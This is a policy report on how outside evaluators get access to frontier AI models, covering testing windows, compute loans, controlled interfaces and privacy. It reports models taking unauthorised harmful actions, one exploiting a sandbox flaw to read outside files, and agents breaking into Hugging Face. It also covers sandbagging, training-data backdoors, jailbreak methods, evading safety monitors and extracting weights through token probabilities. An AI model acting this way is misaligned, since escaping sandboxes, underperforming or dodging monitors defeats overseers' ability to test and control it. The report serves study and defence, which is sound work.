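A possible explanation emerged later in the month. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The companies had just released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* (Business Standard).

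The request may also explain Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1, but this is less certain. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the request prompted the decision, while Mint reports only that Anthropic "appears" to have followed it. A US official told Politico that the government applied this policy to every new frontier model. Yet UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Both can be true if US testers had Astra first, but the policy may also be newer or looser than the official implied.

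On 11 October, Butcher relayed a Telegraph report that the US administration had already restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The next day, Narayan said that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. Asked how long the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

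UK AISI missed an opportunity to check Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulation, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The institute was unusually well placed to do so. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that UK AISI had reported in August, so it already had a test on which to compare the two models. It could have tested Fable 5.1, which shares the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards block much of the cyber and biological work that an evaluator would want to examine. Other outsiders did test Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reported that an external partner saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the closed test environment) to read files outside. The company rated the incident as low severity.

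Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. His argument is good for models on sale in Britain. It's less clear that a British law would have helped here, because a law that applies when a company enters the market wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering to anybody in Britain. Parliament could try to pass a broader law, but the companies, the staff and most of the computers are in the United States, whose government had asked for the delay.

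UK AISI's capacity gives it some bargaining power. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that it has more overall capacity than US CAISI. A developer that wants its safeguards tested well has a reason to give the institute access, at least while the developer's own government permits this.

The public has little way of knowing when an agreement has lapsed. In January 2026, Narayan declined to tell Parliament whether the institute had received the latest models from four US developers, saying the government "does not give a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the US, campaigners had to ask the White House in September to publish its framework for voluntary reviews, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

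### Longer windows or standing access

Developers have reasons to keep testing windows short. Testing takes up staff time, much of it just before a launch, when staff have the least to spare. During UK AISI's work on biological safeguards, OpenAI's technical teams met the testers about once a week and built special configurations for them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that checks on the model itself cost more and delay releases more than checks on security systems or company governance, and that their results go out of date fastest. Their paper covers internal audits, but outside evaluators run many of the same tests.

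An evaluation window delays a launch only if it lasts longer than the developer's own final checks. Starting with an earlier checkpoint avoids the delay, but later changes to the model can affect the results. When Anthropic compared snapshots of Opus 4.6 from different points in training, some did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic used the highest score from any snapshot. An outside evaluator with only one checkpoint can't do that, and the checkpoint may be the weakest one in the field they are testing.

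Evaluators can deal with part of this problem by re-running a small, fixed set of tasks on the final version. If the scores have changed by more than chance would explain, the earlier results are out of date. The re-run takes perhaps a day, so the possibility that the model will change is a poor reason to deny evaluators the earlier checkpoint.

A longer window is most justified when a model may be near a dangerous threshold. A week's delay costs the developer some revenue and perhaps helps a competitor. But if evaluators wrongly conclude that the model is safe, millions of users could gain access to a dangerous capability, and withdrawing the model afterwards won't undo what they have done with it. For a minor update to a well-understood model, a few days of standard tests are probably enough.

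But longer windows fit badly with the pace of releases. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of about 110 days between major releases. A four-week window would take up a quarter of that time. In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 only 21 days apart. A four-week window for Opus 5.5 would have opened before Fable 5.1 was released, and the same evaluators would have been testing both models at the same time.

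With standing access, evaluators work with a developer's models continuously, so the scaffolds, security checks and contracts are already in place when a new checkpoint arrives. UK AISI's work with OpenAI ran from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. The testing produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports, including some on ways to get harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Anthropic has given government researchers similar access to models at several stages of development.

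US CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent also benefited from continuing after the launch. Early access helped its team learn how the system was built, and the team then attacked the released version. OpenAI fixed the exploit the team found within one business day of hearing about it. If CAISI's access had ended at release, someone else might have found the exploit first.

OpenAI concluded from these two projects that ongoing collaboration can go deeper than one-off testing before a release. The company chose which projects to describe, but the conclusion is plausible because evaluators spend so much of a short window on setup. The main drawback is that evaluators who spend months helping to repair a safeguard are then judging their own work. Without a release date, they may also never have to give a verdict. A developer could keep the deadline by combining standing access with a short check of each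 final version, done by people who hadn't worked on the repairs and published on launch day.

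## Lending computing power to evaluators

If an experiment needs more processors than an evaluator has, more time with a model won't help, but the evaluator can rent or borrow processors. Here, a "compute loan" means processors or cluster time that an evaluator uses for a set period and then gives back. The term isn't settled, and the usual terms in public schemes are "award" and "allocation". Lenders usually measure loans in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

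The lender can be a public facility, a cloud company or the developer. Public facilities don't sell frontier models, but they have many other applicants. Cloud companies have far more hardware, though some have a stake in the developer under test, as Microsoft has in OpenAI. They also tend to lend dollar credits, which the evaluator can spend on processors, but credits don't guarantee that enough processors will be free in the week they're needed. Only the developer can lend processors with a closed model already running on them.

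### Public computers in Britain and the United States

Britain's scheme is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia processors. A machine in Cambridge called Zenith replaced an older one, Dawn, in October 2026, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a guide for applicants from the public research funder UKRI. The terms in this table come from that guide, the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* and UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. The last column shows how many processors an award could keep running day and night.

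| Route | Who may apply | GPU-hours | Length | Processors in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in universities, industry and elsewhere | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Fewer than 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations developing AI products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | About 9 |
| AI Open Access | UK researchers and AI developers | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | About 6 to 320 |

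Gateway suits a small evaluator best. Its stated purposes include benchmarking and testing new code, and successful applicants can expect to start about a month after applying. Officials sort applications into three tiers. They serve the top tier first, give priority to people who haven't used the scheme before, and choose partly at random when there isn't enough computing power for everyone. Random selection makes it harder for officials to favour friendly applicants, but an evaluator who wants to study a model released last week can't count on being chosen.

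Evaluators outside universities may also have to contribute their own money. On a feasibility study, for example, the lent hours can make up at most 70% of a small organisation's project costs. If UKRI valued 10,000 hours at $30,000, the whole project would have to cost nearly $43,000, and the organisation would have to cover the remaining $13,000.

Safety researchers have used Isambard-AI. Computer Weekly reported that when its first phase opened, the minister for AI named the AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called, among the organisations that would benefit. University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes two of the institute's projects. In one, UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model during pre-training, the first and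 longest stage of training. The number barely changed with model size. In the other, UK AISI worked with Geodesic Research, which trained models from scratch on invented news and fiction about AI. Stories of badly behaved AI made the models more deceptive and power-seeking, and stories of well-behaved AI had the opposite effect even when they made up only 0.1% of the data.

Neither experiment would have been possible through a developer's API, because both required control over all of the model's training data. But both were about how models in general go wrong. A regulator can't use them to determine whether a particular company's new model is safe, although the backdoor result does suggest what to look for in that model's training data.

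The largest British awards are less suited to evaluators. AI Open Access, which has 8 million GPU-hours to award, supports work in "AI for Science" areas such as nuclear fusion, medical research and materials. Safety testing is not on the list, though an evaluator might qualify under "AI-driven research and scientific discovery".

The American scheme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire two years later. Government Executive (2026) reports that it is now becoming a permanent programme. The National Science Foundation, which is setting up a centre to run it, says the pilot supported more than 800 research projects and has over 25 private partners. Both universities and US non-profits can apply, according to the grants database Granted AI, and reviewers consider requests every month.

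NAIRR combines machines from many providers, so a project's resources depend partly on which machine it requests. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide for staff at the University of California, Riverside, recommends NAIRR for training jobs that need hundreds of processors, and describes smaller start-up projects for testing code before a full proposal. NSF's announcement of the new centre mentions AI research and scientific discovery but not safety evaluation. The focus areas in Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* are mostly scientific, such as cancer treatment and power grids. Other AI research "may secondarily be considered", so evaluators can apply but have lower priority than scientists working in the focus areas.

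NAIRR also requires projects to produce open and publishable results. This protects evaluators from a lender who would prefer them to keep quiet. But the requirement is awkward for anyone testing whether further training could make a model help with a biological weapon, because a full account of a successful attempt would show others how to repeat it.

### The hardware for a trillion-parameter model

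Suppose an evaluator suspects that an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, or weights, is sandbagging on questions about pathogens, and wants to read its activations while it answers. If each weight takes up one byte, the weights fill 1,000 GB. A common type of server has eight processors with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in all, so the evaluator needs two servers just to hold the weights. Many models of this size use only a small part of their weights for each token, but the evaluator still has to hold all of them in memory because the next token may need a different part. The evaluator can keep some weights in slower, cheaper memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

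Two servers have 1,280 GB, which leaves 280 GB for the text the model is working on and for the evaluator's measurements. If the model has 60 layers, and each layer produces 7,000 two-byte numbers per token, saving every activation takes

$$60 \times 7{,}000 \times 2 = 840{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

per token. A 10,000-token transcript then produces 8.4 GB, and a thousand transcripts produce 8.4 TB, which has to go on disks. The evaluator can save a lot of space by choosing one layer for the probe, which reduces the total to 140 GB.

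Computing gradients takes more memory. The program has to keep its intermediate results while it works backwards through the layers, and these take up more space for longer texts. If it computes gradients for the weights and not just the activations, it also has to store a gradient for each weight. At two bytes per weight and two per gradient, the weights and their gradients take up 4,000 GB, or seven servers.

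Fine-tuning the whole model takes much more memory. A common method keeps 16 bytes for each weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages used to adjust each update. A model with a trillion weights would need 16,000 GB, which would fill 25 servers and leave no room for the text.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less hardware than full fine-tuning because the evaluator freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. A billion extra weights at 16 bytes each add only 16 GB, so two servers may be enough for short texts and three for long agent transcripts. LoRA is often enough to train away a model's refusals. But if an evaluator fails to make the model dangerous with LoRA, an attacker with the resources to retrain the whole model might still succeed.

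Rental prices vary with the contract and the demand for processors. The table assumes $3 per GPU-hour and a 30-day month.

| Work on the model | Memory before text | Servers | GPU-hours a month | Rent a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations, one-byte weights | 1,000 GB | 2 | 11,520 | $34,560 |
| The same with two-byte weights | 2,000 GB | 4 | 23,040 | $69,120 |
| Gradients for every weight | 4,000 GB | 7 | 40,320 | $120,960 |
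| Fine-tuning the whole model | 16,000 GB | At least 25 | 144,000 | $432,000 |

Each dollar on or off the hourly rate changes the cheapest row by $11,520 and the dearest by $144,000.

A full Gateway award would run the two servers for 26 days. It might last longer, since Isambard-AI's processors have more than 80 GB of memory each. But Isambard offers no general access for testing outside its awards, so debugging uses the same hours. If the evaluator needs a week on all 16 processors to get the model working properly, that uses more than a quarter of the award. Fine-tuning the whole model for a month would take more than fourteen Gateway awards.

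### Why borrowed processors don't open a closed model

All of this assumes that the evaluator can download the weights. An evaluator who was lent all of Isambard-AI to study GPT-6 Astra would still have to send prompts to OpenAI and wait for the answers. UCR's guide lists API credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models alongside NAIRR's processors, so researchers get the usual black-box access to these models even through a national computing programme. For white-box work on a closed model, the lent computing power has to be on the developer's own servers or in a sealed environment, where the evaluator can use the weights but not copy them.

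The same was true of gpt-oss until OpenAI published its weights. After that, borrowed processors could have helped outsiders repeat the company's dangerous fine-tuning, but before release outsiders would have needed OpenAI's cooperation as well. They would also have needed people who knew how to do that kind of fine-tuning.

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to lend computing power on its own premises. It promised Apollo Research "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", as quoted by the blogger Zvi, and made the same promise to Transluce. It did not specify in that promise how much computing power was "needed". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI will pay for the computing and provide devices and infrastructure on site for six weeks. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests on the models. It can also request more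 access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason to grant the requests.

Evaluators who run tests on the developer's servers don't necessarily get white-box access. Apollo will be able to send queries to intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. An ordinary API account wouldn't allow this, but sending queries is still black-box access, regardless of how much computing power is used.

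Evaluators need the developer's software too. Mother Jones reports that in October 2026 METR requested access like an employee's, including training code and simulation tools. Without these, even an evaluator with thousands of processors inside the company couldn't repeat part of a training run to see whether it produces the same bad behaviour.

Computing power is also a poor replacement for people. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. More computing power would have produced more of this output without giving the researchers more time to check it.

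### Loans and credits compared

An evaluator who only wants a model's answers should usually choose the credit over a loan of computing power. Renting two servers for a month costs $34,560, which would buy about 785,000 short questions and answers at the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier. A loan makes sense when the evaluator needs to read activations, compute gradients or retrain the model, or needs so many answers from an open model that running it themselves is cheaper.

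Privacy is another reason to borrow computing power. A developer can normally see every prompt that an evaluator sends through its API, including the questions in a secret test. OpenAI said in 2025 that it gave evaluators "zero-data retention where needed", meaning that it didn't store their exchanges, but evaluators have to trust the company to do this. When they run an open model on a public machine, the model's developer sees none of their work. But the facility's staff can see who is using the processors and for how long, and UKRI shares applications with a government department, so the work isn't secret from the state.

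Evaluators have the least privacy when they borrow computing power on the developer's own servers, because the company can monitor the devices, the network and the jobs. It has good security reasons to do so, but its staff could also learn during the study which behaviours the evaluator is looking for, and fix only those before the report comes out. Evaluators can partly protect themselves by writing some tests in advance and giving a third party a sealed copy, which would later show whether they had changed the tests under pressure.

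When a credit runs out, the evaluator can pay for more, as long as the developer still offers the model. Their prompts, code and results are on their own computers. The end of a loan is more disruptive. Gateway users must spend their hours within three months and can get an extension only in exceptional circumstances. They can ask once for 50% more hours, but only if they have used more than 90% of the award and still have time to use the extra hours. A careful researcher who spends two months on small trials before the large run will therefore find it hard to qualify for the extra hours. Users can apply again, but each application has to stand alone, and newcomers have priority.

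With an open model, an evaluator can copy the files before the loan ends and rent processors elsewhere. Copying 8.4 TB of activations takes about 19 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, so they should start before the last day. If the work is done on a developer's servers, the model has to stay there, and probably most of the recorded data does too. An evaluator who finds something odd in the final week can then follow it up only if the developer extends the loan. It would be sensible to agree in advance on extra time, perhaps a week or two, that the evaluator could use without asking permission again.

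When a developer is short of capacity, lending processors is harder on it than giving credits. It can mix requests paid for with credits among its customers' requests and slow them down at busy times. If it sets aside 16 processors for an evaluator, it can't use them for anything else that month, even while the evaluator is asleep or reading transcripts. If the evaluator keeps them busy 40% of the time, each hour of use costs two and a half times as much as it would if they were always busy. If the developer could have earned $10 an hour from each processor, it loses about $115,000 in sales over the month, more than three times the market rent.

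For a frontier developer with 100,000 processors, lending sixteen takes up only 0.016% of the fleet, so a shortage of capacity is a weak reason to refuse a study of activations. It's a better reason to refuse to repeat part of a training run. If the original run used 20,000 processors for two months, repeating 5% of it would take 1.44 million GPU-hours, or $4.3 million at $3 an hour.

Lenders can save capacity by lending hours in a shared queue, as the British scheme does, instead of whole servers, but evaluators then have to wait their turn. A queue is fine for recording activations overnight, since the program can save its progress and stop when someone else needs the processors. Debugging through a queue is frustrating, because each attempt may take two minutes and depend on the result of the last. Reserving a few processors for debugging and providing a larger number through the queue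 would probably suit both sides.

Public lenders have less to spare. Every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol. A month of reading activations on 16 processors would take about 0.3% of the machine, and a month of fine-tuning the whole model nearly 4%. Some of the competition comes from the government's own industrial policy. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* says that start-ups backed by the fund can receive up to a million GPU-hours each. A full award would run the 16-processor study for more than seven years. The first of these companies include Prima Mente, which is using its million hours to build a model for diagnosing dementia from blood tests, so an official who gave the time to evaluators instead would have to justify that choice.

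## Controlled interfaces and the risks they are meant to contain

An evaluator who wants to read a closed model's activations has to work on machines the developer controls. The developer can provide access through a controlled interface, which is a program that accepts the evaluator's analysis, runs it next to the model and sends back only the results. How restrictive this interface should be depends on what could go wrong without it.

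### The RUSI matrix

RUSI's taskforce on secure access has published a detailed account of the risks, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper is based on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 with engineers, evaluators, red teamers, security specialists and policy experts, some of them from frontier developers. The participants commented on drafts between the workshops and reviewed the paper with other specialists early in 2026. Google supported the project. The paper covers only closed models and leaves out access by regulators and law enforcement.

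Each row of the matrix is a type of access and each column is a kind of harm. A "high" rating means the access is a primary mechanism of the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps significantly, and "low" means it contributes only a little or indirectly. A dash marks cells judged not applicable.

| Access to | Model theft | Rebuilding from know-how | Tampering | Jailbreaks | Weapon use | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the project |
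|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, reading | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, changing | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
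| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and scaffolding | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Read access to a model's internals gets a "high" for theft because a person who can read the weights can copy them, along with the model's design. Access to training data gets a "high" for rebuilding the model because the methods and data pipelines behind the data amount to a blueprint.

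Even plain queries get a "high" rating for jailbreak risk because an attacker can write prompts that make the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its safety training. Attackers can also use an unusual format that the model learned in pre-training but its safety training never covered, or study which requests the model refuses and work around the pattern.

The ratings describe how much a type of access helps an attack, not how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do. The "high" for accidentally exposing evaluation results is therefore not comparable to the "high" for stealing the weights. The row for reading internals also combines activations and weights, so seeing one layer's activations for an afternoon gets the same rating as being able to download the whole model.

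At least one rating in the matrix also conflicts with the rest of the paper. Access to tools and scaffolding includes login tokens, and the paper elsewhere lists stolen credentials among the risks of that access, but the matrix marks this cell as not applicable. The paper describes its ratings as indicative and says that revisions are expected.

Few of the incidents behind the matrix involved evaluators. In the closest case, Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and the full model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A controlled interface avoids handing out the weights. In other incidents, criminals used Claude to develop ransomware, and thieves stole a customer-service chatbot's tokens. These incidents show that such attacks happen, but not how often evaluators leak anything.

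Hurel and colleagues pair each risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls. Against theft, they suggest

- protected hardware and environments that don't allow exports;
- logs of each session and security screening of staff;
- a contract that requires evaluators to destroy the data afterwards.

They suggest using credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for closing accounts and an end date in the contract to prevent access from outlasting the project. An evaluator who discovers a dangerous capability would have to tell the developer within an agreed number of hours. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls and shares responsibility for most of the others with the evaluator.

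### How secrets get out

Token probabilities look harmless but can reveal part of a model's design. At each step, a typical language model turns an internal list of $h$ numbers, $x$, into a score for each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary:

$$z = Wx$$

Here $W$ is a fixed table with $V$ rows and $h$ columns, and the scores $z$ determine the token probabilities. Suppose $V$ is 100,000 and $h$ is 8,000. Different prompts produce different lists $x$, but every set of scores is a weighted sum of the same 8,000 columns. Once an attacker has collected about 8,000 sets, each new one is a combination of those they already have. This tells them $h$, the width of the model, and they can go on to recover much of the information in $W$, but not the model's other layers.

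Nicholas Carlini and others used this idea in 2024 to steal part of a production language model through its API. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite that work as a reason developers might restrict token probabilities. But a developer can still share some of them. If the interface only ever returns the probabilities of the answers A, B, C and D, an evaluator can score a multiple-choice test, but an attacker can find at most four dimensions, no matter how many questions they ask. The list of tokens has to stay fixed, because someone who could choose four different tokens each time could gradually assemble the full set of probabilities.

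A rival can also copy a model's abilities by distillation, training another model on its outputs. In 2025 OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have done this with large numbers of automated queries. Any paying customer can try this, so giving an evaluator access to a public model adds little risk. Access to unreleased models or raw chains of thought adds more, because customers can't buy it. Developers can watch for distillation by reviewing query patterns, since a copier usually wants answers on many subjects. Distillation is easier to distinguish from an evaluation that covers only hacking than from a broad test of general ability.

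Leaked details of safeguards help attackers find gaps in them. If a document describes what a safety monitor looks for, an attacker can reword a request until it no longer fits the description. Bucknall and colleagues add that developers also have a commercial reason to keep safeguards secret, since good ones make a model easier to release.

A helpful-only model poses a more immediate danger, because anyone who steals the evaluator's password can use it without a jailbreak. The developer can limit the damage with hardware security keys, short-lived credentials and a cap on requests. It can also restrict the model to the test environment, though some cyber tests need an outside connection.

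Know-how is hard to contain because evaluators often work with several rival companies. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that estimate, a company that learned everything a rival had discovered in the past four months could save

$$1 - 2^{-4/8} \approx 29\%$$

of the computing power for its next model. If computing for the training run cost $500 million, that would be worth about $146 million. No evaluator is likely to learn that much, and rivals make many of the same discoveries independently. Still, one useful training trick could be worth far more than an evaluator's fee, and an evaluator could remember it without copying a file.

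### Running the analysis on the developer's servers

A controlled interface works because evaluators often don't need to see the data they analyse. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) points out that researchers can train a probe on activations without viewing their exact values, or switch off part of a model and watch how the model's behaviour changes without knowing what values that part had. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this "de facto white-box" access, meaning that the evaluator can run any process on the model indirectly but can't copy its weights.

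A study of sandbagging, with the kind of probe described earlier, might go like this:

1. The developer tells the evaluator which layers they may use. The evaluator writes the code and debugs it on a small open model.
2. The evaluator submits the code with labelled transcripts of honest attempts and instructed failures.
3. The developer checks that the code will return only the agreed results.
4. The server passes the transcripts through the model, records the activations at one layer and trains the probe on most of them.
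5. The server tries the probe on the remaining transcripts, sends the evaluator the scores and deletes the activations.

For the trillion-parameter model in the previous section, a thousand long transcripts produce 140 GB of activations at one layer. If the interface returns one four-byte score per transcript, the results take up 4 KB. The developer could limit all output to 1 MB a day without hindering the evaluator. At that rate, smuggling out 1,000 GB of weights would take more than 2,700 years.

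An output limit doesn't protect small secrets, such as the number of layers in a model, which fits into a single byte. The probe reveals a layer's width because it has one coefficient for each number in the activations, so the developer may prefer to keep the probe on the server and let the evaluator use it there. A program written to leak information could hide it in the last decimal places of an accuracy score. Rounding the results makes this harder, but the developer still has to check the code.

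These checks slow exploratory work. Researchers who study the insides of models often notice something unexpected and want to investigate it straight away. If each new program needs a two-day review, an evaluator can try only ten in a month of 20 working days. The developer could speed this up by approving standard operations in advance, such as training a probe or switching off one component, and reviewing by hand only programs that do something else.

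Bucknall and Trager examined what researchers wanted from such an interface by reviewing 66 safety papers and interviewing 12 AI researchers. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, relied solely on an API. Fourteen used models that the researchers or their organisation had built, nine used open models and two used a mixture. Five of the 15 papers on evaluation used only an API. The sample started from papers by five AI organisations, so it probably contains too many insiders.

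Seven of those interviewed, all academics, said that access often determined which projects they took on. Eight said that they lacked basic information about models. In the report's example, an author tried to explain a model's behaviour on the assumption that the developer had trained it with human feedback. After publication, credible sources told the author that the developer hadn't, which made the explanation irrelevant.

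Bucknall and Trager recommended a research API with

- more information about each model and its training data;
- token probabilities and a choice of sampling methods;
- stable versions that stay available after newer ones come out;
- fine-tuning;
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

Activations aren't on this list of core features, although the paper predicted they would become important if interpretability matured. A developer could therefore provide everything on the list and still not let an evaluator build the sandbagging probe.

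### Enclaves, proofs and clean rooms

With an ordinary interface, the evaluator has to trust the developer to run the right code on the right model. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, reduces the need for that trust. It is a sealed part of a computer that keeps its data hidden even from the machine's owner. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program it loaded, and both sides check that the fingerprint matches the code they agreed on. The developer then supplies the key to the encrypted weights, and the evaluator the key to the encrypted questions. The program runs inside the enclave and releases only the agreed results.

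Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep both sides' inputs private, but wrote in March 2025 that it was unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. A RUSI paper recommended them for access to weights in 2026. Highly skilled attackers might still infer secrets from an enclave's timing or power use.

An enclave also can't by itself establish that the weights inside it belong to the model the public uses. The developer would have to publish a fingerprint of the weights and let someone check it against the model running on its public service.

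Cryptography could remove the need for special hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights, runs a test and then proves that the model with this fingerprint achieved the reported score. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. In a simple version, however, the developer has to see the test questions to run the model on them. Tlaie and Farrell considered it an open question whether such proofs would scale to the largest language models. They wrote that homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, was far from ready for modern models.

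Some evidence doesn't suit an automated interface. An evaluator who wants to know whether a company ignored an internal warning, for example, has to read documents. Gomez and colleagues list tiered access, limits on time and volume, and clean rooms among the options for giving auditors access to sensitive information. In a typical clean room, visitors read documents or code on computers with no outside connection, and the host checks their notes before they leave. This protects files well, but visitors still remember what they read. The checks also let the developer remove embarrassing notes along with secret ones, unless the contract says what it may take out.

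Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation to remote evaluation for security, because the developer keeps full control over its systems. But they think that without a global body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, governments would resist compulsory visits by foreign evaluators, which could look like espionage. Voluntary visits avoid this problem, but they suit a small team better than a large research community because someone has to host and supervise each visitor.

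### Secrets on the evaluator's side

Evaluators have secrets as well. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements mostly protect developers and do too little for the people testing their models. They define the problem with sets. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. Let $P_E$ and $R_M$ be the corresponding sets for the evaluator's secrets and the owner's requirements. The two have a mutual privacy problem if

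$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing$$

Each side needs something the other wants to keep secret. For example, the evaluator may want the model's activations, while the developer wants to read the evaluator's prompts to make sure nobody is misusing or copying the model.

A test loses its value if the developer trains on the questions, which can happen by accident when stored prompts end up in the training data. A model that can answer half of all questions of a certain kind would score 60% if it had memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. A developer could also train the model to refuse that fifth, which would lower its score to 40%. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the lower score would make the model look safer, even though it could still answer half of the questions that weren't on the test.

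Concern about leaks has already limited some tests. Bucknall and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, and not on its most secret set. Leaks matter even more when the questions are dangerous, as they may be in a test of cyber skills that could affect national security.

An evaluator can look for contamination by comparing the model's scores on old and new questions. With 200 of each and a score near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about five percentage points. If the two sets are equally difficult, a 20-point gap would be strong evidence that something was wrong, but a five-point gap could easily be chance. Sending the new questions through the developer's API exposes them, so the evaluator has to keep writing more.

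Several of RUSI's recommended controls make this problem worse. Session logs and reviews of query patterns help a developer detect theft, but they also show the developer what honest evaluators are testing. A developer could automate part of the review and let its staff read prompts only after an alarm. On a helpful-only model, though, the alarm will go off constantly when the evaluator asks about pathogens. A third party could hold the logs instead, but secrets can leak from the third party too.

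### Questions about a quarter of a million conversations

Anthropic has tried a similar arrangement with data about how people use its models. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) described in August, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR studied conversations with Claude without reading any of them. Each team received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

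The teams used Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) developed to find patterns in millions of conversations without having people read them. A researcher writes a question, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers it for every conversation. The tool groups similar answers into categories and drops any category with too few conversations or users. The researcher receives a description of each remaining category and its share of the total.

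Anthropic reports some early results. The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved people giving Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. METR is using conversations with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to estimate how much time AI saves, and its preliminary findings suggest that newer models save more time. Claude estimates how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR found that these estimates correlated with the times developers took in an earlier study.

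Totals can also leak information. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by level of frustration. If the tool reports that 70% were low and 29% were medium, and omits the third category because it is too small, a reader can infer that one user was highly frustrated. This harms the user only if the reader can identify them.

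Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify people from the results. They didn't identify anyone, although they linked one category to a popular open-source project by its distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per category substantially in future studies, which will protect users better but make rare misuse harder to study. Misuse that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 25 times in a sample of this size, so a minimum of 50 would hide it completely.

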